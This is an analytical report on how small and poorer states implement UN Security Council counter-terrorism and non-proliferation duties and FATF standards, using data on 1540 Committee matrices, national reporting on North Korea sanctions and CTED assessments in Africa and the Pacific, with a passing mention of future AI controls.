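# Universal security duties and low-capacity states: the implementation record and what it suggests for AI controls

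## Which security duties bind every state, and what do they demand?

A universal security duty is a security rule that international bodies expect every state to write into its own law and enforce, whatever its size, wealth or exposure to the danger. For most of the twentieth century, states took on obligations about weapons or crime by choosing to join treaties. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the fifteen-member UN Security Council began to require all states to pass the same laws against terrorism. In 2004 it did the same for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in private hands. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members, makes similar demands on illicit finance, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

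Many poorer and smaller states have adopted these rules but cannot fully carry them out. The implementation gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what a state does. Worldwide controls on AI chips, data centres or models would place similar demands on states with no AI industry.

### How the Security Council can bind every state

UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII. Article 39 lets the Council determine that a threat to the peace exists, Article 41 lets it choose measures short of force, and Article 48 lets it decide whether all members or only some must carry them out. Article 103 makes these obligations override any conflicting treaty.

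A Security Council resolution can contain both binding and non-binding paragraphs. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (Security Council Report, 2008) traces a formula that diplomats have promoted as good practice for drafting binding text: a finding that a threat exists, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides". A paragraph in which the Council "urges" or "calls upon" states is normally a request, even in a Chapter VII resolution. Both resolutions discussed below contain the full formula as well as requests.

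In 2004, Brazil and Algeria argued that the weapons resolution did not need Chapter VII, and Brazil pointed out that Article 25 already made Council decisions binding. The United States replied that the draft imposed binding requirements but was "not about enforcement". That description fits both adopted texts, since neither penalizes a state that falls short. A government that thinks the Council has overstepped also has little recourse. Chatham House concluded that states must treat any resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up a case and rules on the Council's conduct.

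### What the resolutions require

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)* seventeen days after the September 11 attacks. It requires every state to make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, and to freeze the assets of the people involved "without delay". States must also deny them safe haven, punish terrorism as a serious offence, help other states' investigations, and run border and identity-document controls that stop terrorists from moving. The resolution calls upon states, but does not require them, to exchange operational information, join the terrorism conventions, and report to a new committee within 90 days on what they have done to comply.

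In The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal*, the counter-terrorism specialist Naureen Chowdhury Fink calls this intervention in national law unprecedented. Fink counts more than 40 counter-terrorism resolutions since Resolution 1373, on subjects from aviation security to foreign fighters. Resolution 1373 has no end date, and the Council was still reviewing the threat at a meeting in September 2026 (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

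Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, after the exposure of a nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan. All fifteen Council members voted for it, according to the meeting record of the UN Security Council (2004), but the other 176 UN members had no vote. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* concerns non-state actors, meaning people or organisations acting without the lawful authority of any state. Every state must refuse to support such actors in seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must adopt and enforce laws that forbid them to make, acquire, move or use these weapons, or to finance any of these activities. It must also control the weapons and related materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, policing its borders and regulating trade in them.

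States without a relevant industry are not exempt. However, the text repeatedly asks for "appropriate" controls without defining the word, so a government can argue that a low risk needs only a modest system, and there is no fixed standard for checking that argument. In paragraph 7, the Council also recognised that some states lack the legal infrastructure, experience or resources to comply. It invited other states to help on request but did not require them to.

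Reporting is even looser. The Council called for first reports by 28 October 2004, but the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* require no template and leave the form and content of each report to the state.

The sanctions on North Korea target one government, but most of the work of implementing them falls on other states. The UN Security Council began them with resolution 1718 in 2006 and added to them until 2017. The Council's published summary lists dozens of separate duties. A state must inspect cargo to or from North Korea that crosses its territory, limit each North Korean embassy to one bank account, and strike North Korean ships off its register. It had to send North Korean workers home within 24 months of 22 December 2017. It may not host North Korean police trainers or buy North Korean statues. Some of these duties require much more than a written prohibition. A ship registry,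 for example, cannot exclude North Korean vessels unless its staff can find out who really owns a ship. A panel of experts supported the Council's sanctions committee from 2009 until the panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024.

### How FATF reaches states that never joined it

The G7 group of rich democracies set up FATF in 1989 without a treaty, and paragraph 48 of the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) states that the document is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". FATF's main product is a list of 40 Recommendations, which include making money laundering a crime, checking the identity of bank customers and finding out who owns a company.

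The Recommendations spread through nine regional bodies, including the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering and the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF). To take part in FATF as an associate member, a regional body must endorse the Recommendations and run mutual evaluations of its own members, which are peer reviews of one jurisdiction's laws and results. South Africa is the only African country on FATF's 2019 membership list, but regional bodies for West, Central, and Eastern and Southern Africa hold other African governments to the same standards. The whole network covers over 200 jurisdictions, according to CFATF's *Global Network*.

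These governments have some voice through regional bodies, which attend FATF's plenary meetings and contribute to drafting, but FATF's members make the decisions by consensus. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a paper by the anti-corruption research centre U4, found little public information on how much influence the regional bodies have in practice. It says FATF can open a review of any jurisdiction that does not take part in a regional body, blocks timely publication of its evaluation, or scores badly. The review can lead to the jurisdiction being placed on the grey list, FATF's public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. Banks treat a listing as a sign of risk, so ignoring FATF's standards can be expensive even though they have no legal force.

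The two systems also overlap, because FATF's mandate includes assessing how well jurisdictions carry out the financial parts of the Council's resolutions on terrorism and proliferation. On weapons, the Council can bind states, but its 1540 Committee disclaims any role in measuring compliance. FATF does send inspectors, though it has no power to bind states.

### From a rule to a result

Whatever its source, a duty of this kind passes through roughly the same steps before it has any effect on a smuggler or a financier:

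1. Pass a law that forbids the conduct or requires a licence for it, and that sets penalties.
2. Name an agency with the authority and budget to apply the law.
3. Train staff, and replace them when they leave.
4. Detect a breach, which takes information about trade, money or people.
5. Investigate it well enough to produce evidence.
6. Punish the offender through a court or an administrative fine.
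7. Report to the international body that set the duty.

A legislature can finish the first step in one session, but the middle steps are ongoing, and each depends on the one before. As a hypothetical example, suppose customs officers notice half of all illicit shipments, investigators build a case in half of those, and courts convict in half of the cases. Only one shipment in eight then ends in a penalty, even though no single office looks especially weak. FATF's reviews once focused mainly on legal texts. Its *Mutual Evaluations* explains that experience showed laws on the books were not enough, and assessors now concentrate on whether the system works.

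In practice, states don't always follow this order. A state can report before it has trained anyone, and agencies may need to settle who does what long after the law has passed. In July 2026, 22 years after the Council adopted resolution 1540, Gambia's defence ministry and the UN disarmament office held a two-day workshop where officials exchanged information about their roles under the resolution, according to The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026).

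### What one paragraph of resolution 1540 asks of a small island

The 1540 Committee keeps a matrix for each state, a table of the measures on record for each duty. In the matrix for Solomon Islands, a Pacific archipelago state, the 1540 Committee (2020) marked several rows on securing nuclear material "not applicable", the code for states that have formally declared that they possess no such materials or facilities. No equivalent code is in use for the trade duties. Goods can pass through a country's ports whether or not it makes anything, and a broker there can arrange deals by telephone.

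The matrix breaks border and trade controls into 16 rows. Each row has separate boxes for nuclear, chemical and biological items, once for the law and once for its enforcement, which makes 96 boxes. Together with paragraph 3 of the resolution, the rows imply something like this:

| Activity | Law | Office | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export and re-export | Power to license listed goods and technology, check the end user, and stop unlisted goods bound for a weapons programme | Licensing authority, with customs at the border | Matching a product's specifications to a control list; judging whether a buyer is genuine |
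| Transit and trans-shipment (moving goods between carriers in a third country) | Power to open and hold cargo that is only passing through | Customs and the port authority | Picking out suspicious containers from shipping documents; recognising what is inside |
| Brokering (arranging a deal between parties in other countries) | A licence rule or offence that covers local residents and companies | Licensing authority, company registry, police | Following contracts and payments for goods that never touch the island |
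| Finance and transport services | Power to forbid paying for or carrying such a shipment | Financial intelligence unit, shipping regulator | Connecting a payment or a charter to a controlled cargo |
| Penalties for all of the above | Criminal or civil sanctions | Prosecutors and courts | Proving what the goods were and what the trader knew |

A small state already has some laws that count towards these duties. The Committee counted Solomon Islands' Customs and Excise Act of 1960, administered by the Comptroller of Customs, towards the controls on export, transit and trans-shipment. It also counted a firearms law that covers noxious liquids and gases towards the chemical controls, and a biosecurity law towards the biological ones. Eight of the 16 rows are blank, including brokering, end-user controls, re-export and the financing of shipments. A blank means that the Committee had too little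 information, and a filled box does not prove that a state has met its duty. Still, the pattern is unsurprising, because ordinary customs law gives officials power over goods that pass through a port and was never meant to cover an intermediary who arranges a sale between two foreign companies.

The matrix is also somewhat more demanding than the resolution. It has rows for a catch-all clause (the power to stop unlisted goods) and for intangible transfers such as emailed designs, neither of which is mentioned in paragraph 3. The Council only called upon states to develop control lists "when necessary". A government with four or five people to spare for the whole subject might reasonably ask which rows can wait, and neither document gives an answer.

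States can borrow laws more easily than they can borrow skills. Wilton Park's *Strengthening strategic trade controls in the Caribbean* records that Caribbean governments have asked for a licensing framework, a control list and training in targeting risky cargo, and that customs officers at a workshop in Kingston, Jamaica, practised identifying nuclear and radiological goods in a port. Even a trained officer may have little time or information to work with. The policy institute Pacific Forum (2019) pointed to the volume and speed of transit traffic in Asia-Pacific ports, missing documents, and the port's lack of contact with the main parties to the deal. It recommended simpler trade controls for Southeast Asian countries than for developed economies.

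### Cannot, will not, or sees no point

A low-capacity state is short of the staff, money, legal skills or institutions needed to carry out a duty. Researchers rarely observe these shortages directly, so they use indirect measures. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per head. The UN's list of least developed countries is based on income and on measures of health, education and vulnerability to shocks. Fragility indices, such as the Fund for Peace's Fragile States Index, also measure political and social strain.

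All of these are rough guides. None of them shows how many licensing officers a state has, or how many prosecutors who can handle a proliferation case. Income per head is especially misleading for very small and very large states. A fairly prosperous small state may have only one official covering several treaties, while India has long been in the lower-middle-income group and runs a nuclear industry. Capacity also depends on the duty, since a state that polices its airport well may be unable to trace a shell company.

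A state may fail to carry out a duty because of low capacity, unwillingness or low relevance, and low capacity calls for different remedies from the other two. An unwilling state is able to act but does not want to, perhaps because the trade brings in fees or because powerful people profit from it. Low relevance means that the state does not object to the duty but ranks it far below more pressing work. Paragraph 7 of resolution 1540, which offers assistance, addresses only low capacity.

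O'Neil Hamilton's *Beyond Performative Non-Proliferation* (2024) describes governments that lack the capacity to carry out their 1540 duties and also see them as a low priority. Hamilton, who coordinated 1540 work for Caribbean states, portrays motivated officials with small budgets, high staff turnover and many reports due under other weapons treaties. Their governments put food security, health care and education first, which Hamilton considers understandable. The result is often "a largely performative exercise", with statements of support and token measures. This is one practitioner's testimony, but it comes from work with scores of officials in several regions. WorldECR's *Reframing export controls* (2025) likewise names limited engagement by the authorities among the reasons for slow progress in Latin America and the Caribbean, despite international funding.

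The three can look identical from outside, because each leaves the same empty box in a matrix, but they should respond differently to events. Money and training should mainly help states that cannot act, while pressure should move an unwilling government but cannot supply a missing prosecutor. Low relevance shows up in comparisons. If a customs service regularly catches drugs but never looks for dual-use goods (civilian items with weapons uses), its priorities are a likelier explanation than a general lack of skill. Alex Reed, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, observed that Caribbean governments worry most about drugs and small arms, and proposed building on those priorities, since resolution 1540 might help them stop that smuggling.

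Real cases tend to mix the three. U4 cites a UN finding that some countries rushed through anti-money-laundering laws under threat of sanctions and later retreated from applying them because they lacked political will, funds and technical know-how.

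## What do missing, late and thin national reports show?

The 1540 Committee visits states only by invitation, so most of what it knows comes from governments' reports about themselves. Many governments missed the first deadline in October 2004. UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted* gives an early count of 67 states that had still not reported, from the Committee's chairman, the Romanian ambassador Mihnea Ioan Motoc. By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one report, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025).

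### The eight that never reported

The eight states that have not submitted a first report are Chad, Eswatini, The Gambia, Guinea, Mali, Mauritania, North Korea and Somalia. This list comes from *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report on Preventing Terrorist Access*, by the Somali broadcaster Kaab TV. *Somalia, The Gambia and Guinea encouraged to comply with reporting requirements*, by the network Parliamentarians for Global Action, confirms three of the names. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2023) put the number of states that had reported at 185, with no new first reports over the previous year. The number was still 185 in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), so the same eight states were presumably still missing.

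North Korea is the exception, because a government that builds nuclear weapons has the officials to write a report. It is also under Council sanctions. The other seven are all African, and all but Eswatini are on the UN's list of least developed countries. Soldiers have taken power in Chad, Guinea and Mali since 2020. Kaab TV reports that Somalia's government controls little beyond the capital and that corrupt officials help sell arms to militias.

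Poverty and conflict can't be the whole explanation, though, because governments in similar trouble have reported. Nine states, six of them African, sent their first reports between the Committee's comprehensive reviews of 2016 and 2022 (Bosman 2024, *Towards the Next Decade*). The six included Guinea-Bissau and the Central African Republic, which was in a civil war.

A missing report does not show that a government rejects the resolution. Guinea and Mali asked the Committee for assistance in 2018, according to the meeting record in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2019). The Gambia, which held its 1540 workshop in July 2026, is also on the list of non-reporting states.

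The Committee contacted all eight of these states in June 2024, according to the 1540 Committee (2025), and wrote to them again in September 2025. A much larger group, 61 states in the Committee's 2022 count, had filed only one report. If a government last reported in 2005, the Committee may not know whether the country's licensing office has since opened, closed or lost its only trained officer.

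### What the matrix percentages measure

The Committee's experts record information from national reports and other official sources in a matrix for each state. For the 2022 review, the Committee had on record 79% of all possible measures for the duty not to support non-state actors, 77% for the prohibitions on making, acquiring or using the weapons, 51% for border and export controls, and 40% for securing materials.

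This order roughly matches the resources each duty requires, since a prohibition needs little more than a law, while export controls also need trained staff. The low figure for securing materials may be less alarming than it looks, since some states have very little to secure.

The regional differences are wider. Bosman reports a rate of 86% for the UN's group of Western European and other states in both 2016 and 2022. The African Group rose from 30% to 38%, but its gain on border and export controls was only 4%, among the smallest of any region.

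Even the eight-point rise in Africa is hard to interpret. When a state reports for the first time, the experts can fill in boxes for laws that have existed for decades, as they did with Solomon Islands' customs act of 1960. If the six new African reporters had each gone from an empty matrix to the regional average of 38%, they would account for about four of the eight points without having passed any new laws. The real effect was probably smaller, because the experts also use public sources and had probably filled in some of the boxes already.

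The matrix also doesn't show whether a recorded measure is enforced. It has a column for enforcement, but a state can fill it by citing a penalty or naming an agency. The column has no place for the number of licences an office refused, containers customs opened or cases prosecutors brought. A state with a good statute and no inspectors can therefore look the same as one that stops shipments. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, several export control officials argued that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge a system by, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), the newsletter of the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

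### One small state's reporting year

Officials and researchers often blame thin reporting on reporting fatigue, meaning that governments send fewer or worse reports as the demands pile up. The load is real. A small state with no arms industry that has joined the main weapons treaties faces a calendar like this:

| Report | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, confidence-building forms | 15 April | Political commitment |
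| Chemical Weapons Convention, protective programmes | About 30 April | Treaty duty |
| Anti-personnel mine ban | 30 April | Treaty duty |
| Cluster munitions ban | 30 April | Treaty duty |
| UN report on military spending | 30 April | Request |
| Arms Trade Treaty, imports and exports | 31 May | Treaty duty |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | 31 May | Request |
| UN programme of action on small arms | Every second year | Political commitment |

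That makes seven reports in one year and eight in the next, nearly all due within about six weeks in spring. Other requests arrive irregularly. The 1540 Committee asks for updates, the UN's counter-terrorism assessors send surveys, and FATF's regional bodies request evidence for their evaluations. Between March 2016 and December 2017, the Security Council adopted five resolutions on North Korea that each required a new report, with deadlines as short as 30 days.

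Many of these reports are short, and a state that neither makes nor exports weapons can answer some of them in a single line. Most of the work is asking customs, the police, the army and the health ministry whether anything has changed, and getting a minister to approve the answer. In a small foreign ministry, one person may do all of it. This is consistent with Hamilton's account of motivated officials with too many reports due.

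### What 670 reports on North Korea reveal

The sanctions on North Korea are a useful test because eight resolutions asked every state for a report. In *The Value of Reporting*, Atwood, Giezendanner and Timmermans (2023) counted all 670 reports that governments had sent by October 2022, in a study for the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva. Only 130 of the 192 UN members other than North Korea had ever reported: all 43 in Europe, 39 of 46 in Asia, 20 of 35 in the Americas, 24 of 54 in Africa and 4 of 14 in Oceania.

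Richer states reported much more. In the table, the averages include the states that never reported:

| Income group | States | Never reported | Average number of resolutions covered, out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 59 | 7 (12%) | 6.0 |
| Upper-middle | 52 | 12 (23%) | 4.1 |
| Lower-middle | 53 | 26 (49%) | 2.7 |
| Low | 27 | 17 (63%) | 2.1 |

Fragile states were also less likely to have reported. Of the 50 least fragile states on the Fund for Peace's index, 48 had reported, against 22 of the 49 most fragile. Atwood and colleagues suggest that fragility may explain better than income does why some states' reporting improves or declines. Their figures don't really separate the two. About 37% of low-income states had reported, and so had 36% of the 25 most fragile states, which are largely the same countries. The argument for fragility rests on a few states that changed over time.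 Venezuela reported once, in 2016, and then stopped as its economy collapsed, while Iraq sent all its reports from 2016 onwards as it became less fragile. These cases are suggestive but too few to settle the question.

The exceptions are more informative. Sudan and Eritrea are among the 20 most fragile states, yet both reported on all eight resolutions. The seven high-income states that never reported are all small island states. Five are in or near the Caribbean (Barbados, Trinidad and Tobago, the Bahamas, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Antigua and Barbuda), and the other two are Seychelles and Nauru. In countries this small, income per head is a poor guide to government staffing.

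The study counts reports without grading them, but it does comment on their content. Governments often wrote that they had taken "all measures required" without naming any. Some listed treaties they had joined but not the laws that put the sanctions into effect. Others named a law without explaining how it applied, or replied only that they had no relations with North Korea. The sanctions committee had published a template that asked for measures "in detail", so these states had instructions.

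Missing and late reports can also lead readers to underestimate what a country has done. Zambia had never reported, although it passed a law in 2018 that covers some of the sanctions measures. Namibia adopted its law in 2014 but did not tell the committee about it until 2017.

China, by contrast, sent ten reports, often detailed ones, and covered every resolution. Yet a RAND Corporation analysis, which Atwood and colleagues cite, found far more North Korean evasion activity in China than in any other Asian country between 2010 and 2021. A government with a large and competent foreign ministry can write a good report whether or not it enforces the rules.

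### Does reporting wear out?

If fatigue were the main problem, reporting should get worse over time. The Arms Trade Treaty provides a way to check. It regulates international sales of conventional weapons, and its members must report their imports and exports every year. *Status of Reporting*, a presentation by the treaty's secretariat (Nijs, 2026), shows that 70 of the 115 states that owed a report for 2025 (61%) had sent one by late August 2026. The secretariat had also received 94 one-time reports on national laws, while 116 were due.

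The reporting rate that the secretariat presented at the first annual conference after each reporting year fell from 72% for 2015 to 54% for 2017. Since then it has stayed between 54% and 64%, with no steady decline. This rate allows a fairer comparison than the share of reports received to date, which is 87% for 2015, because governments have had a decade to finish those reports. The number of states that owed a report also grew, from 61 for 2015 to 115 for 2025, and some of the states that joined later may have had fewer staff to begin with.

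The share of reports made public has fallen more clearly than the number of reports. States kept 8% of their reports for 2015 private and 30% of those for 2025. Reporting fatigue is a poor explanation for this, since a government that withholds a report has already written it.

Nijs also lists 11 overdue reports that arrived between March and August 2026, all from the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles, with five from Seychelles. None of these states had reported on North Korea by October 2022. They could evidently clear a backlog when somebody made time for it, which suggests that small administrations work in bursts and that a missed deadline does little to predict whether a report will ever come.

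The Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee has largely stopped using written reports as its main tool. In the years after 2001, it sent governments rounds of questions about how they were carrying out resolution 1373. The *Assessments* page of CTED, the Committee's expert body, links to national reports from 2001 to 2006 and notes a decision not to publish later ones. CTED now prepares a confidential assessment of each state, partly from outside sources, and visits some states.

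CTED does not say why the early rounds ended, but the likely reasons are that each set of answers led to more questions and that governments were falling behind. UN News put the number of overdue reports across the UN's counter-terrorism panels at more than 100. A 2004 plan to revitalise the Committee had also called visits necessary for effective monitoring, presumably because a state's own answers could not show whether its laws worked. The change probably gave the assessors better evidence but left much less of it available to outsiders. The Council also ended the experts' public global surveys in 2021.

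### Fatigue, low relevance or refusal

The North Korea data give only modest support to the idea that states stopped reporting because they were tired of repeated requests. About 68% of the 670 reports came after the Council tightened the arms embargo in 2016, when requests were arriving fastest. Five of the eight resolutions date from 2016 and 2017, so that share does not show a large increase in reporting, but exhausted governments would have sent far fewer reports.

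Low relevance is a better-supported explanation. African states reported most on resolution 2270, which extended the embargo to small arms, a pressing problem for many of them. They reported least on resolution 2397, which dealt with oil, metals and migrant workers, and only 11 of them submitted a report on it. Their response varied with the subject, even though the ministries and their shortages were the same. Resolution 2397 also came last, when African officials may well have been tired. In Europe, Asia and the Americas, however, the least-reported resolution dates from 2013, before the rush began.

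Location and trade mattered too. North Korea's seven nearest neighbours reported on all eight resolutions. African countries with one of the world's biggest ports reported on 5.7 resolutions on average, compared with 2.3 for the continent as a whole, and the gap was similar in the Americas. Countries with big ports also tend to have better customs services, so capacity explains part of this difference. Bangladesh, which has such a port but never reported, is an exception.

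However, a government can misjudge whether the subject is relevant to it. The RAND analysis found entities linked to North Korea in 38 of Africa's 54 countries. The Bahamas runs one of the world's largest ship registries, which must exclude North Korean vessels. The subject matters to such a country even if it has no dealings with Pyongyang and no official asks about it.

Refusal is the hardest explanation to detect from reports. Of the eight states missing from the 1540 record, only North Korea is an obvious case, and China's reports show that a state can complete its paperwork while being unwilling to enforce. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of bad faith and more reasonably suggests a small or overstretched administration with other priorities. Fatigue probably explains late and vague reports better than missing ones.

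If international bodies treat every missing report as defiance, they will mostly put pressure on poor states and small islands, and overlook states with staff who can draft good reports.

### Templates, coordinators and help with drafting

Several bodies can share one form when they need the same information. The Arms Trade Treaty and the UN Register both cover weapons imports and exports, and governments can let the treaty's secretariat pass their report on to the UN disarmament office. This happened with 59% of the reports for 2025, up from 39% for 2021, according to Nijs. Those governments have one fewer report to file in the spring. Better software has helped less, and the share of states using the treaty's online reporting tool fell from 18% for 2018 to 8% for 2025.

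Reports under Resolution 1540 mainly cover laws and agencies, so a state can't reuse an arms trade form for them. A more promising approach is to keep one up-to-date file of the state's relevant laws, penalties and responsible offices, and to copy from it when reporting to the 1540 Committee and the sanctions committees and under the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The North Korea reports offer some support for this. Nine of the ten low-income states that reported covered several resolutions, and the ten covered more on average than the middle-income states that reported. Writing the first report seems to be the hard part, and covering more resolutions in it takes relatively little extra work.

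Regional help has a longer history and less clear results. The Institute for Security Studies' *Making progress* describes an African Union official assigned to the resolution and the first all-Africa workshop on it, which South Africa hosted in Pretoria in November 2012. This work may have helped six African states send first reports between 2016 and 2022, but nobody has shown that it did. First reports then stopped coming. In May 2026, the UN disarmament office held the first joint meeting of the 1540 coordinators for Africa, Asia and the Pacific, the Americas and the wider European region. According to the office, participants at a related meeting in March complained of tight donor budgets.

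The Committee also encourages each state to name a contact person. The number that have done so rose from 136 in 2021 to 157 by March 2026. Contacts change jobs, however, and 20 states had to update or name theirs in 2025. The training course in Panama that December was the first for contacts in Latin America and the Caribbean since 2016. Many officials there must therefore have taken up and left the role without attending one.

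Direct help with drafting is the most intensive remedy. The Committee's experts help governments write voluntary action plans, which set out what a state intends to do and in what order. By November 2025, 39 states had submitted 48 plans, and the Committee had visited four states in the previous year to work on theirs.

Costa Rica's plan gives an idea of the effort involved. The Organization of American States led a first workshop in August 2025. A second, in April 2026, had German funding and more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions, and the plan was still in preparation after that. Costa Rica is a stable country with a functioning civil service, and it's hard to imagine Chad or Somalia doing the same. It would be more realistic for an expert to draft their first reports from public laws and send each to one official for correction. Such a report would be thin,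 but it could at least identify the right office to call.

### Preparing for the 2027 review

The Committee has to complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027. It agreed on a working method in December 2025 and has started to update the matrices. It asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. Officials can correct what the experts have already entered instead of writing a full report, but this moves much of the work to the experts.

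The Committee's Group of Experts should have nine members, but only six were in place in March 2026, according to Security Council Report. That left each expert with about 32 countries instead of about 21. Every matrix contains hundreds of boxes, and the laws behind them are in many languages. The Committee also had no chair at the time, because Council members were still negotiating who would lead their committees. The United States gave the annual briefing instead, as that month's president of the Council.

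The Council's members also disagree about what the experts may do. Any Committee member can currently block an expert's proposal by objecting to it. The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less closely, while Russia wants them under strict direction and has accused others of trying to expand the experts' mandate. In November 2025, the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Those meetings are the easiest place for an expert to meet the one official in a small state who handles the subject.

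The previous review also needed extra time, and the Council extended the Committee's mandate in February 2022 so that it could finish (1540 Committee, 2022). A further delay would be tolerable, but a rushed update would do more damage. If six experts cannot search for new laws in the states that don't submit reports, those states' matrices will stay as they were in 2022, and the 2027 percentages will understate any progress in the countries with the fewest staff to report it.

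## What have UN counter-terrorism assessors found in low-capacity states?

CTED, the Counter-Terrorism Committee's expert body, reported in its public surveys of 2009 and 2021 that governments in West and Central Africa and in the Pacific had passed many of the laws that resolution 1373 requires but seldom used them.

### How an assessment works

CTED's confidential assessment of each state begins with a desk study, which the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee calls a Detailed Implementation Survey. Elizabeth Joyce, a CTED section chief, explained in *Presentation on the Global Implementation Survey 2021* (2021) that the experts ask every state the same questions.

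A visit requires the host government's consent. Specialists from INTERPOL (the international police organisation), the World Customs Organization and similar bodies often join the team, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). Some visits cover everything the Security Council has asked for, while others are narrower. In Lebanon in October 2026, the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee looked only at criminal justice and law enforcement.

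CTED then drafts a report with recommendations. The assessed state must approve the report before the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee adopts it, as Bonnefont, Sarfati and Ipe explain in *Continuity Amid Change* (2021), a brief for two research institutes. The Committee gives the state 30 days to mark confidential passages and nine months to report what it has done about the recommendations. It may also ask for an oral briefing within 15 months.

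Many years can pass before CTED returns to a country. It went back to Jamaica in June 2026 to check recommendations from 2017, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessment Visit*. Its November 2026 visit to North Macedonia followed up on visits in 2006 and 2011, according to the Committee's *News Articles*.

By June 2026, CTED had made more than 220 visits to more than 122 states, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Hungary makes the Counter-Terrorism Committee's assessment visit report public* (2026). That leaves about 70 states it has never visited. It had visited 117 states as of 2021, so the number has grown by only about one a year.

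Most of the visit reports are confidential, and even UN aid agencies need a state's permission to read its report. Outsiders must therefore rely on the global surveys, which mostly give the number of states in each subregion without identifying them. According to Joyce, the 2021 survey sometimes names states to praise them, but never to shame them.

### West and Central Africa

The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2009) assessed 23 states in West and Central Africa as one group. Ten of them had made terrorist financing a crime in line with the relevant treaty. Twenty had set up a financial intelligence unit, an office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions and passes leads to the police, but only two of these units were operational.

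CTED's *Global survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2021) divided the region into 15 West African and 11 Central African states. It added Angola and Burundi and counted Cabo Verde twice, so the totals don't match exactly. Legal progress is clear in both groups. All 15 West African states had made terrorist financing a separate offence. In Central Africa, a 2016 regional regulation gave seven states a common definition of the crime without waiting for each parliament to act. West Africa's monetary union had used a directive, which each member has to write into its own law. Two years after the directive was adopted in 2007, only two of the eight members had done so.

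Far fewer states used these powers than acquired them. Eleven West African states could freeze suspected terrorist funds without delay, but only one had done so under resolution 1373, after a request from two other states. Most Central African states had not used their freezing powers either. In West Africa, a plausible reason is that much of the terrorist money is cash, which an order to a bank cannot freeze. The reason is unlikely to be a lack of such money, because groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State effectively controlled some areas.

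The intelligence units had improved, but unevenly. Those in West Africa appeared to have their own budgets and trained staff, although two still analysed reports by hand and few reports reached prosecutors. Eight of the ten units in Central Africa lacked resources and control over their own finances.

Border control changed least. In 2009, most INTERPOL offices in the region were not connected to all of their country's border posts, and officials in almost every state processed information by hand. In 2021, manual registration was still normal at West African land crossings. Five Central African states had computerised entry and exit records, mainly at international airports, while land and sea posts used paper. CTED's recommendations for West Africa included supplying every land crossing with electricity and an internet connection. Without these, officers can't check passports against international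 databases, even if the law requires it.

Prosecutors had made more progress. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had all created specialised terrorism units, and Mali's courts tried 142 suspects between 2017 and December 2020, convicting 113 of them. These figures make the system look somewhat better than it was, since 49 of the 62 people convicted in the latest court session were not present.

In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, soldiers are often the first to reach the scene of an attack, and sometimes the only ones. They detain suspects and collect evidence, usually without training in either. In one state that CTED does not name, hundreds of cases ended in dismissal or acquittal years after the arrests, mainly because the army had recorded too little about why it detained people and investigators could not find more evidence so long afterwards.

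In 2009, CTED blamed a lack of money and technical resources, poor coordination between agencies, and language barriers between neighbouring countries. In 2021, it also pointed to political instability and to large areas where the state was absent. In three states, investigators were in the capital and had few means of reaching attack sites. In one state, foreign partners helped magistrates travel to the regions for hearings.

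CTED rated the terrorist threat in West Africa as extremely high, so governments there can hardly have thought it irrelevant. Yet some of the worst-affected states had not specifically outlawed terrorist recruitment, and only three of the 15 West African states regularly assessed the threat. Enacting a new offence costs little, so lack of money is a weak explanation for the missing recruitment laws. Instability or a lack of legal drafters seems more likely.

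Not every new law is an improvement. CTED warned that most West African states defined terrorism so broadly that officials could apply the law too widely. Most also allowed exceptional procedures, such as longer police custody, without setting a date for them to expire.

### The Pacific Islands

Both surveys covered the same 12 Pacific states, so the comparison is simpler:

| Measure | 2009 | 2021 |
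|---|---|---|
| Terrorist financing is a crime | 6 states, to an adequate standard | 11 states, as a separate offence |
| Terrorist recruitment is a crime | 6 states | 10 states |
| INTERPOL membership | 5 states | 9 states |
| Financial intelligence units | 12 set up, 3 operational | None fully functional |
| Assets frozen under resolution 1373 | Not stated | None |
| Terrorism trials | Not stated | None |

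CTED applied a stricter test to intelligence units in 2021 than in 2009, which may explain why the units seem to have become worse. In 2009 it asked whether a unit was operational, and in 2021 whether it was fully functional, with satisfactory staff, training and equipment. A unit could have improved a good deal and still failed the second test.

Border officers had gained little from their governments' new INTERPOL memberships. CTED knew of only one state that had given front-line officers access to INTERPOL's databases, and it knew of none that could effectively screen travellers against the Council's sanctions list.

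No Pacific state had suffered a terrorist attack, so the absence of trials is not in itself a failure. But CTED doubted that these countries could handle a complex case, since their populations are small and they often hire foreign experts to staff their attorney-general's offices. It attributed weak controls partly to severe resource constraints, and also noted that governments considered the threat low and gave their limited police time to other crimes.

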